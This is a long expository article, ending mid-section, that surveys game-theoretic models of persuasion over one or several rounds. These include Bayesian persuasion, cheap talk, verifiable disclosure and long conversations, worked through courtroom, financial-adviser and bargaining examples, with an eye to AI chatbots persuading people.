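# Persuasion over several turns between AI systems and people with bounded rationality

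## The single-message model of persuasion

Persuasion is the attempt to change what somebody believes or does by giving them information, rather than by paying them, threatening them or making an option easier to take. Kamenica (2019) makes the same distinction in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. The party that gives the information is the sender, and the party that takes it in and then decides is the receiver. Senders include lawyers, lobbyists, salespeople, advertisers and now large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text and produce language. LLMs mostly work in conversation, so a person who doubts the first message can say so and get a second one that answers the doubt.

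Game theory is most complete for a much simpler situation, in which the sender has one message and the receiver reasons without error. That situation provides the vocabulary for longer exchanges and a benchmark, which is how much a sender could achieve against such a receiver.

### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts are. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of error equally. The state is the defendant's guilt or innocence, which she is unsure about. Her prior, the probability she gives to guilt before hearing from the prosecutor, is 0.3, and he shares it. Her posterior is the probability she gives to guilt after hearing from him. She convicts when her posterior is at least 0.5 (the paper assumes that she convicts when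 she is indifferent, at exactly 0.5), so if she hears nothing she acquits everybody.

Bayes' rule takes her from prior to posterior:

P(guilty | message) = P(message | guilty) × P(guilty) / P(message)

The denominator is the overall probability of the message across guilty and innocent defendants. To use the rule, the judge has to know how often the prosecutor would send this message if the defendant were guilty and how often if the defendant were innocent. If the prosecutor says "guilty" in every case, her probability of guilt stays at 0.3, but if he says it only when the defendant is guilty, it rises to 1. A Bayesian receiver therefore can't interpret a message without some belief about when the sender would send it.

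### What the sender can prove or promise

Economists have four main models of a single message, which differ in what links the message to the state. The courtroom example has a different result under each model.

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the model its standard form. If the prosecutor has only cheap talk, he wins no convictions. He would make any statement that made the judge more willing to convict, whether or not the defendant was guilty, and the judge knows this and ignores it.

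In a disclosure model, the sender holds checkable evidence that he can withhold but not forge. Suppose the prosecutor always has proof of whether the defendant is guilty. He shows it when the defendant is guilty. When he shows nothing, the judge infers that he is hiding proof of innocence, and acquits. So the judge convicts exactly the 30% of defendants who are guilty. When evidence comes in many grades, the sender with the best evidence shows it, which makes silence look worse, so the sender with the next best shows his too, and so on until hardly anyone gains by silence. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that he has none, because his silence may then mean only that he has nothing to show. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) uses this assumption to prevent unravelling.

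In costly signalling, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973 with education as his example, the cost of sending a signal depends on the truth. If able workers find a degree easier to get than other workers do, employers can treat it as a sign of ability even when it teaches nothing useful. In the courtroom example, suppose that a trial costs the prosecutor the equivalent of 0.2 convictions when the defendant is guilty and 1.2 when the defendant is innocent, because a false case takes much more work to build. The prosecutor then takes only guilty defendants to trial, so the judge can convict everyone who is tried. The conviction rate is again 30%, and the prosecutor's payoff is that rate minus the cost of the trials. The cost can also come from lying itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats cheap talk as the case where a lie costs nothing, and any positive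 cost of lying turns the talk into a costly signal.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for how his messages will depend on the state before anyone knows what the state is. The receiver sees this rule, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. This commitment lets the prosecutor in their example win a conviction 60% of the time.

### How the committed prosecutor reaches 60%

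The prosecutor's rule is an investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, and he must by law report the full result. His best investigation always yields "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and yields "guilty" with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 and for 3/7 of the other 70, which is another 30. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so when the judge hears "guilty" her posterior is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. In the remaining 40 cases she is certain of innocence and acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

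The prosecutor cannot do better than this. If the investigation flagged innocent defendants any more often, a "guilty" report would leave the judge's probability of guilt below 0.5, and she would never convict. If it cleared some guilty defendants, he would lose convictions he could have had. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features are general, apart from some special cases. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right, and when she does what he wants, she is usually indifferent between that and another action. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100 (30 rightful convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without it. An investigation that always found the truth would have let her decide all 100 correctly.

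The general method of solution is a picture. Put the judge's posterior on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical one. The graph is a step, at 0 for every posterior below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. An investigation splits the prior of 0.3 into several posteriors that average back to 0.3. When there are two of them, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, above 0.3, of the straight line that joins the two points on the graph. The best line runs from the corner at posterior 0 up to the edge of the step at 0.5, and above 0.3 its height is 0.6. If one does this for every prior, the best heights trace out the concave closure of the graph, the lowest concave curve that nowhere dips below it, like a string pulled tight over the top. In symbols,

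V(μ₀) = max over τ of E_τ[v(μ)], subject to E_τ[μ] = μ₀

where μ₀ is the prior, μ a posterior, v(μ) the sender's payoff when the receiver holds that posterior, and τ the distribution of posteriors that his rule produces. For the prosecutor V is 2μ₀ up to a prior of 0.5 and 1 beyond it. The sender gains from persuasion wherever V lies above v. If v is itself concave, he does best to reveal nothing. If it is convex, he does best to reveal everything.

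The mathematics of the single-message model is older than the model and comes from the study of long exchanges. Kamenica traces it to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The reports addressed the concern that American conduct over a series of conferences might reveal the nature of the American arsenal.

Commitment is a strong assumption, and whether it is reasonable depends on the institution. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where it is reasonable, including American prosecutors, whom the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, clinical trials whose designs must be registered in advance, and schools that grade by a known policy. They also show that the assumption can be loosened. Outcomes stay the same if the prosecutor can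 withhold results, provided that the judge knows which tests he ran and can verify any results he shows her.

A chatbot's user rarely has anything like this, because she usually cannot see the instructions behind the messages and nothing stops the operator from changing them. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an economist who had been reading about the dangers of persuasive AI suggested the model as a possible tool. The discussion also contains the objection that in most cases nobody could write down the set of possible states. Both points have some merit, and the model is more useful here as an upper limit on the sender's gain than as a description. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain. In the courtroom example, the judge's posteriors average 0.3, so they can reach 0.5 in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases, regardless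 of the number of messages. The committed prosecutor also doesn't need a second investigation after seeing the result of the first because, as Kamenica notes, he can write any such follow-up into the original plan.

### Cheap talk with partly shared interests

The prosecutor's cheap talk failed because he wanted the same thing in every state. When a sender's interests are closer to the receiver's, as they often are, cheap talk can carry some information.

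Suppose an adviser knows the share t of a client's savings that the client ought to invest, where t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The client chooses a share a and wants it to equal t. The adviser earns a small commission and wants a to equal t + 1/10. Each loses the square of the difference between a and the share they wanted.

Exact advice cannot survive here. If the client took the adviser's number at face value, he would add 0.1 to it. If she subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. Vague advice can survive. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with the cut at some point c. On hearing "low" the client picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2, and on hearing "high" she picks the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. For the adviser to keep to the cut, he must be indifferent between the two words when t is exactly c, which means that his own ideal, c + 0.1, lies halfway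 between her two choices:

c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = 0.3

The adviser therefore says "low" when t is below 0.3, which leads her to invest 0.15, and "high" when t is above 0.3, which leads her to invest 0.65. At t = 0.3, the adviser would like her to invest 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts.

The adviser can't use more than two intervals here. The same indifference condition applies at each cut, so every interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even when x is zero. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals don't fit, and the adviser conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium has this form, in which the sender in effect reports only the interval that contains the state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and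 Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

Both sides gain from the vague advice. Compared with no information, it reduces the client's expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.031 and the adviser's expected loss from 0.093 to 0.041. If the adviser could commit to telling the whole truth, his loss would fall further, to 0.01. He would benefit from commitment because the client would believe him, whereas the prosecutor benefited by using it to blur the facts. There is also always an equilibrium in which the client ignores the adviser, who knows this and says nothing useful. The theory therefore allows two outcomes even in this small example, and further rounds of talk can add more.

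### What a sender cannot do on average

In the courtroom example, the judge's posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in 40%, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. For any Bayesian receiver who understands the sender, the posterior averaged over states and messages equals the prior. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility, and a plainer name is the "average-belief rule". It holds because the posterior after each message, multiplied by the probability of that message, is the probability that the claim is true and the message arrives. Adding these products over all messages gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the rule is also the only limit, since for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is an investigation that produces it.

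The rule also implies that if a claim is false, a Bayesian who understands the sender cannot on average come to believe it more. This corollary matters more for deception than the rule itself. In the courtroom example, when the defendant is innocent, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 with probability 3/7 and otherwise 0. This averages about 0.21, which is below her prior of 0.3. When the defendant is guilty, her posterior is always 0.5.

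Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the general statement, which they trace back through I. J. Good to Alan Turing. Let p be the prior probability of the state that is in fact true, ρ_j the probability of message j in that state, and λ_j the probability of message j overall. The expected posterior on the truth is

p × Σ_j (ρ_j² / λ_j)

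and the sum is never less than 1. To see why, take the ratio ρ_j/λ_j, which measures how typical message j is of the true state. Weighted by λ_j, the ratio averages 1, and the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. The receiver's belief in the truth therefore rises on average or, if the messages carry no information about that state, stays put.

Beliefs that move towards the truth on average can still move away from it in single cases. For three in seven innocent defendants, the judge becomes more convinced of their guilt and convicts them. Francetich and Kreps give an example in which most messages mislead. Alice thinks there is a 0.1 probability that her die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5, and a fair one with probability 1/6. If the die is loaded, a single throw still has an 80% chance of not showing a five, which would lower her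 belief that it is loaded to 0.096. A five would raise it to 0.118, so on average her belief rises slightly, to 0.1006. A count of how many people moved towards a falsehood can therefore be alarmingly high even when the average movement is towards the truth.

Francetich and Kreps extend the corollary from one message to any sequence of signals, as long as the receiver knows how likely each signal is in each state. They also derive an upper bound on the chance that the receiver ends up giving the true state a very low probability. If the judge starts at 0.7 for innocence and the defendant is innocent, their bound puts the chance that she ends up below 0.01 at under 8%, however long the proceedings last.

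When a claim can be false in more than one way, evidence can systematically mislead a perfect Bayesian in some of those cases. Suppose that a defendant, his identical twin and a stranger are equally likely to have committed a crime, and that a DNA test matches both twins. If the twin did it, the test always raises the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt from 1/3 to 1/2. If the stranger did it, her belief drops to zero. Her average belief across these two cases is 1/4, which is below the prior, as the corollary requires. But a sender who works only in cases like the twin's can systematically mislead her.

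Kartik and colleagues show that, for a claim that is either true or false, an observer whose prior differs from the receiver's expects the receiver's posterior to land, on average, between the two priors, and closer to the observer's own the more informative the evidence is. Someone who is nearly sure that a claim is false should therefore expect good evidence to persuade a Bayesian receiver that it is false.

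The corollary gives experiments a way to test the model's assumptions. If participants who talk with an AI system come away on average believing a falsehood more than before, then, apart from complications like the twin's, at least one assumption has failed. They may not update by Bayes' rule, or they may update correctly but be wrong about the sender, for example by taking a chatbot for an impartial assistant when the experimenters had instructed it to argue one side. The average shift looks the same in both cases, but telling people about the instructions can cure the second problem and may do nothing for the first.

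### Bounded rationality, and what "harder" means

Bounded rationality means systematic limits in how people update their beliefs, remember, pay attention or reason about other people's motives. A sender can design for the errors these limits cause because they lean in a predictable direction, while purely random errors would give him little to plan around. The judge has none of these limits. She knows how the investigation works, reads its result correctly and never forgets it, and the 60% ceiling holds only for a receiver like her. A judge who overlooked the 3/7 chance of an innocent defendant being reported guilty, and took every "guilty" report as proof, would convict all 100 defendants if the investigation flagged them all.

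People often say that conversation with a boundedly rational person is harder than a single message. "Harder" has at least three senses here, and they apply to different people.

A problem is harder for the analyst when it takes more work to solve or when its solution predicts less. Even a single-message problem can take a lot of work. Kamenica reports that Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu showed in 2016 that computing the sender's best payoff in the general one-message problem is #P-hard, which places it among counting problems at least as hard as those in NP. The task becomes easier if the receiver will settle for an action within a small margin of her best one, and the sender for a payoff within the same margin of his. An algorithm can then find a suitable rule in reasonable time. In a conversation, a sender with ten possible messages on each of five turns has 100,000 sequences to choose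 from, and a useful plan also has to cover the receiver's replies.

Persuasion is harder for the receiver when she needs more knowledge or effort to avoid ending up worse off than if she had not listened. The judge needs to know the prosecutor's rule and apply Bayes' rule. She is then right in 70 of 100 cases, the same as if the prosecutor had said nothing. In a conversation, the rule she has to know also covers how each message depends on what she has just said, and she has to remember the whole rule.

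The effect of a static message, a text that people read without replying, is easier to measure than the effect of a dialogue. Experimenters can give the same message to a thousand participants and compare them with a thousand who read something irrelevant. In a dialogue, each participant gets a different text and writes part of it. If the dialogue has a larger effect than a static message, the cause might be the exchange itself or only the greater amount of argument that participants read.

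The difficulty of analyzing a persuasion problem does not determine how much risk the receiver faces. When a committed sender faces a perfect Bayesian over many turns, the problem may be too hard for any computer to solve, while the receiver stays as safe as she was with one message. A speaker who repeats a single claim ten times is easy to predict, but he may still sway a listener who counts each repetition as new evidence.

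## What theory says about several rounds between rational players

### When a conversation is worth one message

Suppose that the prosecutor in the courtroom example can run several investigations in a row, and that the judge can comment after each one. The defendant's guilt stays fixed. The prosecutor commits at the start to his whole plan, including what he will do after every possible result and comment. The judge has no private information, and she makes one decision, at the end. Under these four conditions, a single message can achieve anything the conversation can.

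To see why, let h be a complete transcript, with messages m₁, m₂, … from the prosecutor and replies r₁, r₂, … from the judge. If the state is θ, the probability of the transcript is

P(h | θ) = Π_t P(m_t | θ, everything earlier) × Π_t P(r_t | everything earlier)

The judge does not know θ, so her replies can depend only on what she and the prosecutor have already said. The second product is therefore the same for guilty and innocent defendants, and it cancels when she applies Bayes' rule. The prosecutor could act out the conversation in private, drawing the judge's replies with the probabilities she would use, and hand her the transcript as one message. The judge would then reach the same posteriors with the same probabilities and make the same decisions. The sender can produce any posteriors that average to the prior, which game theorists who study repeated games call the splitting lemma,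 as Forges notes in *Games with incomplete information* (2019).

Suppose the first investigation leaves the judge's probability of guilt at 0.2 or 0.4, with equal chance. From 0.2, the prosecutor's best second investigation wins a conviction 40% of the time, and from 0.4, 80% of the time, so the average is still 60%. But a careless first investigation can lower his chances. If it moves her to 0.1 in two thirds of cases and to 0.7 in the rest, his best conviction rates are then 20% and 100%, which average about 47%. At 0.7 the judge is surer than she needs to be to convict, and the prosecutor can't undo that extra certainty to win more convictions in the other cases.

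### Cheap talk with a sender who always wants the same thing

If the prosecutor cannot commit, a longer conversation doesn't help him either. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a game in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. If one transcript made cooperation more likely than another, every sender would steer towards it, whatever he knew. So the transcripts carry no information, for any finite number of rounds.

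A sender with fixed preferences can convey some information when the receiver has more options. Forges works through an example by Andrés Salamanca that fits a financial adviser and his client. The adviser knows whether interest rates will rise, and the client thinks the probability of a rise is 0.4. She can buy one of four savings plans. She prefers plan A if her probability of a rise is below 1/4, B if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, C if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and D if it is above 3/4. The adviser earns a commission of 2 on A, 0 on B, 3 on C and 1 on D, whether or not rates rise.

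If he stays silent, she buys B and he earns nothing. Suppose instead that he says "they may rise" whenever they will rise and two thirds of the time when they won't. Otherwise he says "they won't rise", and she buys A. After hearing "they may rise", she puts the probability of a rise at 1/2, so she is indifferent between B and C. If she then picks C two thirds of the time, he expects a commission of 2 from either statement. He therefore has no reason to break the rule, and she can trust that he is following it.

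| What links the adviser's words to the truth | Adviser's expected commission | Client's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 3.6 |
| One cheap-talk message | 2 | 3.8 |
| A trusted mediator, who hears his report and recommends a plan | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Commitment to a rule | 2.8 | 3.8 |

(Forges prints 59/15, or about 3.93, for the client under cheap talk. Her posteriors there are the same as under commitment, so the figure should be 3.8.)

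The adviser loses commission under cheap talk because the client sometimes buys B even though she would be just as happy with C. He needs her to do this, because otherwise he would always say "they may rise". *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows more generally that, under certain assumptions, any cheap talk that affects the receiver's action is inefficient when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

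More rounds don't raise the adviser's figure of 2. Forges reports a theorem that extends this result to all senders whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, and *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) also uses the result that such a sender's best payoff from long cheap talk equals the best payoff from one message. Several rounds can still raise the receiver's payoff in these games. If a salesperson is paid the same for a sale whatever the buyer needs, the theory therefore gives no reason to expect ten messages to persuade a rational buyer more easily than one.

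### Jointly controlled lotteries

When the sender's preferences depend on the state, a long conversation can achieve more than a single message. Aumann and Hart (2003) show this in *Long Cheap Talk*, which characterises everything that two players can achieve by plain talk when one of them is better informed. Their conversations alternate between steps where the sender reveals something about the state and steps where the two players draw lots to decide how the conversation will continue.

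The players can run the lottery themselves, without dice or a third party. Each says 0 or 1 at the same moment. If the numbers match, they take the first path, and if they differ, the second. As long as one player chooses at random with equal odds, the two paths are equally likely whatever the other does, so neither can rig the result. For other odds, they can use a larger range of numbers. For example, to continue with a five-in-nine chance, each names a number from 1 to 9, and they divide the sum by 9. They agree beforehand which five of the nine possible remainders mean "continue".

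This fails if one side speaks after the other. If the sender says 1 first, the receiver answers 1 if she prefers the first path and 0 if she prefers the second, so she chooses the path instead of leaving it to chance. Aumann and Hart call talk in which people take turns, as in a chat with an AI system, "polite talk", and their theorem does not cover it. The players could restore the random draw with a public coin that both trust, or with a sealed number that the first speaker opens after the second has spoken.

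The receiver's belief about the state and the payoff the sender expects in each state can both change as the conversation proceeds. When the sender reveals information, the belief changes, but his expected payoff in any state must be the same after every message he might send in that state, or he would always send the better one. During a lottery, his expected payoffs change and the belief does not. Forges calls such a process a dimartingale, meaning that both quantities stay constant on average from one step to the next and at most one of them changes at each step. The process must end at a point where the receiver takes her best action given her belief.

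In an example Forges published in 1990, an employer interviews a job candidate who knows which tasks he likes. Whatever his tastes, the candidate does far better in a conversation that eventually ends but has no fixed deadline than in any conversation whose maximum length the players know in advance. Forges also proved, in 1985, that a single message achieves everything that any conversation or mediator could if the two players can first observe private random signals that are correlated with each other and unrelated to the state. In effect, the extra rounds substitute for a trustworthy source of randomness.

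### What the extra rounds are worth

In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) apply the idea to the standard cheap-talk model of the adviser and his client. In the earlier example, where t is the share the client should invest and the adviser's bias is 0.1, her expected squared error after a single message was 0.0308.

A conversation of the following form does better:

1. The adviser says whether t is below or above 0.2.
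2. If it is below, the client invests 0.1.
3. If it is above, they hold a lottery. With probability 4/9 the talk stops, and she invests 0.6.
4. With probability 5/9 it continues, and he says whether t is below or above 0.4. She invests 0.3 or 0.7.

The lottery gives the adviser a reason to make his first statement honestly. When t is exactly 0.2, he would like her to invest 0.3. If he says "below", she invests 0.1, and he loses 0.2² = 0.04. If he says "above", she invests 0.3 if the talk continues and 0.6 if it stops, which happens with probability 4/9, so he expects to lose 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04. He is therefore indifferent, as he has to be at the cut. If the talk always continued, he would say "above" for some values under 0.2, and if it always stopped, he would say "below" for some values over 0.2.

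The conversation reduces the client's expected squared error by less than 3%, to 0.0300. A longer exchange cannot reduce it further. Forges reports a 2009 theorem by Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani that, for biases up to 1/8, this kind of conversation does as well as the best possible mediator.

With a bias above 1/4, a single message conveys nothing, but Krishna and Morgan's conversations can convey some information up to a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.35. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes equilibria in which the adviser first says whether t is in a middle range or at one of the extremes. The talk ends if he says "middle", but if he says "extreme", a lottery decides whether he may say which one. With a bias of 0.3, one such equilibrium has a middle range from about 0.05 to 0.96, and the lottery ends the talk about 86% of the time. The client's squared error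 again falls only slightly, from 0.083 to 0.080.

Chen and colleagues also show that both players can gain from going beyond two rounds. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each added round makes both strictly better off, within a class of equilibria in which one message and one lottery outcome always end the talk. They write that economists usually view long cheap talk the way they view tightrope walking, as "admirable, but knife-edge". They respond that the effect appears in the most standard model in the field. Even there, it needs exact indifference, a fair lottery and a shared understanding of what every message means.

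### Proof that comes late

A sender who can prove his claims may gain by delaying the proof. Forges and Koessler (2006) give an example in *Long Persuasion Games*. An expert knows which of two equally likely states, X or Y, is true, and a decision maker chooses among five actions. Each cell below shows the expert's payoff and then the decision maker's.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
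|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
| Y | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 0 |

If the expert can't prove anything, the decision maker takes action 3 and the expert gets 0. Neither a longer conversation nor a mediator changes this, because in each state the expert would rather have the decision maker believe that the other state is the true one.

If he can prove the state but has only one message, proving it gives him 2 in X and 1 in Y. He can do better by always staying silent in Y and staying silent two thirds of the time in X. The decision maker is then indifferent between actions 2 and 3 when she hears nothing, and if she mixes them in the right proportion, he gets 2 in both states.

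With several rounds, he gets 3 in both states. He begins with an unproven hint, which points to the true state with probability 3/4. If the hint is "Y", the decision maker takes action 2 and he gets 3. If it is "X", they toss a fair coin. On heads, she takes action 4, which gives him 4 or 5, depending on the state. On tails, he proves the state, which gives him 2 or 1, respectively. He does so because she would respond to silence with action 3. He averages 3 from the coin toss in either state, the same as he gets after hinting "Y", so he has no reason to distort the hint.

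The decision maker expects 8.31 from this conversation. She would get 7.5 in the one-message equilibrium that suits the expert best, and 10 if he proved the state at once. Whether the delay harms her therefore depends on the alternative. A buyer who sees a seller hold back a test report until late in the conversation can't conclude from the delay alone that the report is bad.

### A state that changes

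The timing of messages matters more directly when the state changes over time and the receiver acts along the way. The best-known paper on this is Jeffrey Ely's *Beeps* (2017). A worker wants to check her inbox once she thinks it likely enough that an email has arrived. Her employer, who knows when emails arrive and wants her to keep working, commits to a rule for when her computer will beep.

Suppose the first email arrives after an hour on average, with the same chance of arriving at any moment, and the worker checks as soon as her probability that it has arrived passes 1/2. If her employer gives her no information, that probability after t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which reaches 1/2 after 42 minutes. If the computer beeps the moment the email arrives, she works until the beep, which takes 60 minutes on average. If it beeps 42 minutes after the email arrives, she can infer from silence only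 that no email had arrived as of 42 minutes ago. The probability that one has arrived since then is at most 1/2, so she keeps working until the beep, which now takes 102 minutes on average.

A report at the start of the day could not do this, because the employer doesn't yet know when the email will come. The rule also works only if the employer commits to it, since once the email has arrived, he would rather the computer never beeped. If the worker suspected that he could switch the beep off, silence would no longer reassure her.

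When the sender can't commit, a long relationship can partly replace commitment. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (2012) examines a sender who repeatedly reports on a changing state to a receiver, who acts after each report. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives the sender no reason to misreport and leaves the receiver no worse off than if she ignored him. The receiver keeps to the arrangement because the sender would otherwise stop giving her information.

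### A receiver who knows something herself

In the collapse argument, the prosecutor learned nothing he needed from the judge's replies. A real receiver's replies often show what it would take to convince her, which a sender would like to know. He can ask, but a rational receiver considers how he will use her answer before replying.

Suppose half of all judges are lenient and convict when their posterior probability of guilt reaches 0.5, and the other half are strict and convict when it reaches 0.8. The prior is still 0.3. If the prosecutor knew which type of judge he faced, he could win 60% of cases before lenient judges and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% before strict ones, which averages 48.75%. If he doesn't know, his best single investigation targets the strict judges' threshold of 0.8 and wins 37.5% of cases before either type.

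The prosecutor cannot recover any of the difference by asking the judge whether she is lenient or strict. A lenient judge gains nothing from an investigation that raises her belief in the defendant's guilt only to 0.5, whereas one that raises it to 0.8 leads her to convict fewer innocent people, so she will say that she is strict. To get the truth from her, the prosecutor has to offer her an investigation as useful to her as the strict judge's, and with such an investigation he wins at most 37.5% of her cases.

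Kolotilin, Mylovanov, Zapechelnyuk and Li proved a general version of this in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2017). They showed that a sender who tailors information to what the receiver reports about herself does no better than one who gives every receiver the same information. This holds when the receiver chooses between two actions, her private information is unrelated to the state, and her payoff is linear in the state and in her type. It also depends on her being free to misreport. If the prosecutor could learn her threshold another way, such as from her past rulings, he would get the 48.75%. The receiver is therefore more at risk from what she reveals unintentionally than from what she chooses to report.

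Asking can help when the receiver's statements are as reliable as the sender's. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021) models a buyer, Bob, and a seller, Sally, who both have private information and can send signals that the other can trust. Sally then sets a price. Suppose the item is worth 1 or 3 to Bob with equal probability, and costs Sally 0 with probability 3/4 and 0.5 otherwise. If neither sends a signal, Sally charges 3, and half of the possible trades fail.

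Bob can get a lower price by sending a signal that groups all the low-value cases with as many high-value ones as he can include while Sally is still willing to charge 1. High-value cases can make up a third of this group if her cost is 0, but only a fifth if it is 0.5. If Bob doesn't know her cost, he does best to act as if it is 0, but when it is 0.5, she charges 3 and the low-value trades fail. Suppose Sally first sends a signal that sometimes reveals that her cost is 0 and otherwise leaves 0 and 0.5 equally likely. Bob then raises the high-value share to a third only when he knows her cost is 0 and keeps it to a fifth otherwise, so every trade goes through. Bob's expected gain is 0.375 with or without her signal, but Sally, who sets the price, raises hers from 1.4375 to 1.5 by signalling first.

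Mao and colleagues show that two rounds are always enough for efficient trade when Bob's value has only two possible levels, and that an example with three levels needs at least three rounds. In general, even when the signals are verifiable, either the players reach an efficient outcome after finitely many rounds, or the best conversation never ends and keeps improving the outcome.

### What the extra rounds cost

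More rounds usually make behaviour harder to predict. However long the players talk, there is still an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, and longer conversations add others. To predict what a particular sender and receiver will do, an analyst has to explain how they both came to expect the same equilibrium, which the theory does not do.

Players may also want to revise a plan partway through. The employer in Ely's example would like to silence the beep once the email has arrived. Similarly, a receiver in repeated cheap talk can keep a sender honest by threatening to act against him if he lies, but carrying out the threat may hurt both, and both may then prefer to drop it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) assumes that the players foresee this and will not rely on such threats. Under that assumption, the receiver can no longer expect her best equilibrium payoff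 and may have to settle for actions that compromise between her interests and the sender's.

The number of possible histories also grows quickly. With two possible messages at each of 20 turns, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible transcripts. If the receiver also has two possible replies to each message, there are about 1.1 trillion. This growth does not by itself make the problem hard to solve, because under the four conditions at the start of this section, an analyst can ignore the transcripts and solve the one-message problem, which in the courtroom example requires two possible messages.

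Claims that long-term persuasion is computationally hard usually come from *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2022), by Gan, Majumdar, Radanovic and Singla, which studies a different situation. In their model, the receiver acts in every period, her actions change the situation she will face next, and the sender has new information each time. If she considers only the current period, a computer can find the sender's best rule in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. If she looks ahead, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Gan and colleagues also found that the sender can efficiently compute a good strategy if he may threaten to withhold future information. The hardness result therefore applies to the worst cases for a sender who wants the best plan against a far-sighted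 receiver, and a sender who accepts a decent plan may avoid the problem.

### Bargaining over the information

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) respond to this difficulty in *Information Bargaining* by changing the game. Standard Bayesian persuasion gives the sender two advantages. He knows the state, and he moves first by committing to a rule, which leaves the receiver to react. In a long relationship, they argue, the receiver could also commit by announcing how she will respond to various rules, and the two sides could negotiate before any information changes hands. If they fail to agree, she ignores the sender and acts on her prior.

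In the courtroom example, the order of moves makes a large difference. When the prosecutor moves first, he wins 60% of cases and the judge is right in 70%. If the judge moves first, she can announce that she will acquit everyone unless the investigation always finds the truth. The prosecutor will accept, because he would rather convict the 30% who are guilty than convict nobody, and the judge will be right every time.

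If neither side moves first, Lin and colleagues propose treating this as a bargaining problem. A standard solution, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Let f be the share of all cases in which an innocent defendant is convicted. The prosecutor gains 0.3 + f, and the judge's rate of correct decisions rises by 0.3 − f. The product is 0.09 − f², which is largest when f is zero. Equal bargaining power would therefore lead to the whole truth in this case, so the prosecutor's extra 30 percentage points come entirely from moving first.

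Lin and colleagues tested the idea on LLMs told to act as rational, self-interested players. They first gave five models 62 problems with known solutions. Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, gave answers that correlated well enough with the theory (0.89 and 0.85) to be used in the long-term persuasion tests. In the basic version, an even division gives the proposer 1/3, and the proposer can get at most 2/3. When one side always made the proposals, o3's proposer averaged 0.66. When the sides took turns, the final proposer averaged 0.49 over 12 runs.

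The second result is weaker support for fair outcomes under alternating proposals than Lin and colleagues suggest. They say that 10 of 12 runs ended near 1/3, but this would give an average of about 0.39, which fits their figure of 0.40 for ordinary bargaining. An average of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.17 would fit half the persuasion runs ending at 1/3 and half at 2/3. The models also knew the full rules and payoffs, so the test shows at most how they solve a stated problem.

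The proposal requires the receiver to know what the sender wants and to be able to check that he follows the rule they agreed on. A chatbot's user can seldom do either. The receiver must also make her threat to refuse believable. The judge can easily refuse the investigation that leads to conviction 60% of the time, since it is worth nothing to her. If the prosecutor offers a slightly more accurate one, refusing it leaves her worse off, and after a "guilty" report she would do better to convict than to carry out her threat. In a long relationship she may accept that loss to get better information later, but in a single conversation she has no later rounds in which to recover it.

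## What theory says about receivers with bounded rationality

### Why packaging doesn't matter to a Bayesian

A sender with a fixed body of evidence can still choose whether to put the strongest item first or last, whether to present everything at once or piece by piece, and whether to repeat items. None of these choices affects a Bayesian receiver who understands the sender.

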